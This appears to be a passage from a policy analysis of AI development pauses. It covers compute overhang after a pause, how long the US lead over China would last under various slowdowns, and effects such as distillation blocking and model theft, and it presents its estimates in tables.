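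Even these delays don't show the effect of compute alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic began blocking distillation more effectively at about the same time. Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because of this blocking. Z.ai instead released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. Scarce compute gives companies a strong reason to find such savings. Barnett thinks China has enough hardware to keep inventing methods, which may be true even if it can't train the largest models.

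### Compute overhang

When a restraint stops companies from training models but not from buying chips, they accumulate unused capacity, called compute overhang. The danger is that they use it all at once when the restraint ends. The AI Futures Project calls such chips "dry tinder" and worries about them most under long international agreements, which might collapse suddenly.

The table shows how far effective compute could jump when a two-year restraint ends, assuming computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, and methods improve threefold.

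| During the two years | Growth in chips | Improvement in methods | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, construction and research continue | 6.8-fold | 9-fold | 61-fold |
| Training and research stop, construction continues | 6.8-fold | None | 6.8-fold |
| Training and construction stop, research continues | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Construction stops, training continues | None | Used as it arrives | None |

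A 61-fold jump is exactly two years of normal growth, so in the worst case, a two-year pause like the one in the top row would delay frontier AI only by the length of the first training run afterward, perhaps three months. Developers would also skip the intermediate models, which give people a chance to notice problems while they are still small.

GPT-5's development is a good reason to think the real jump would be smaller. OpenAI had a promising method and wanted a better model quickly, but using the method at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, time and training data. After two years without practice on large models, companies would have even more to work out. Investors might also buy fewer chips during a pause, and customers would be using many of the existing ones.

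Still, a government could avoid most of the problem by limiting construction too, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. It could also keep inspectors in place after the pause ended. These measures depend on the pause ending in an orderly way. In case an agreement collapses, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", and the MIRI paper's suggested shutdown switches would serve a similar purpose.

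### How long an American slowdown could last

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too, so the simplest estimate, that China would catch up after as many months as it is now behind, is too short. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It separates China's own chips, talent and data from what China gets from the United States, and considers distillation especially important because American companies can do something about it.

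The table starts with a lead of six and a half months and assumes constant speeds, measured against the current pace.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100% | 6.5 months |
| Stopped | 50% | 13 months |
| 50% | 100% | 13 months |
| 72% | 100% | 23 months |
| 72% | 85% | 4 years |

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States currently leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. That implies China would advance at roughly half its current speed. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months, which is closer to the first row. The 72% row is the earlier case in which compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold.

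A one-time cut in compute sets a company back less than people may expect, as ChinaTalk also argues. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, an American company that gave up half its compute would lose about 3.3 months of progress. If it gave up nine-tenths, it would lose about 11 months, more than the present lead.

These estimates assume that American companies can keep their models secret. The AI Futures Project warns that the companies' security can't yet stop a determined government, so China might steal a much stronger model soon after an American company trains it. If the companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they could have a larger lead than if they had kept racing.
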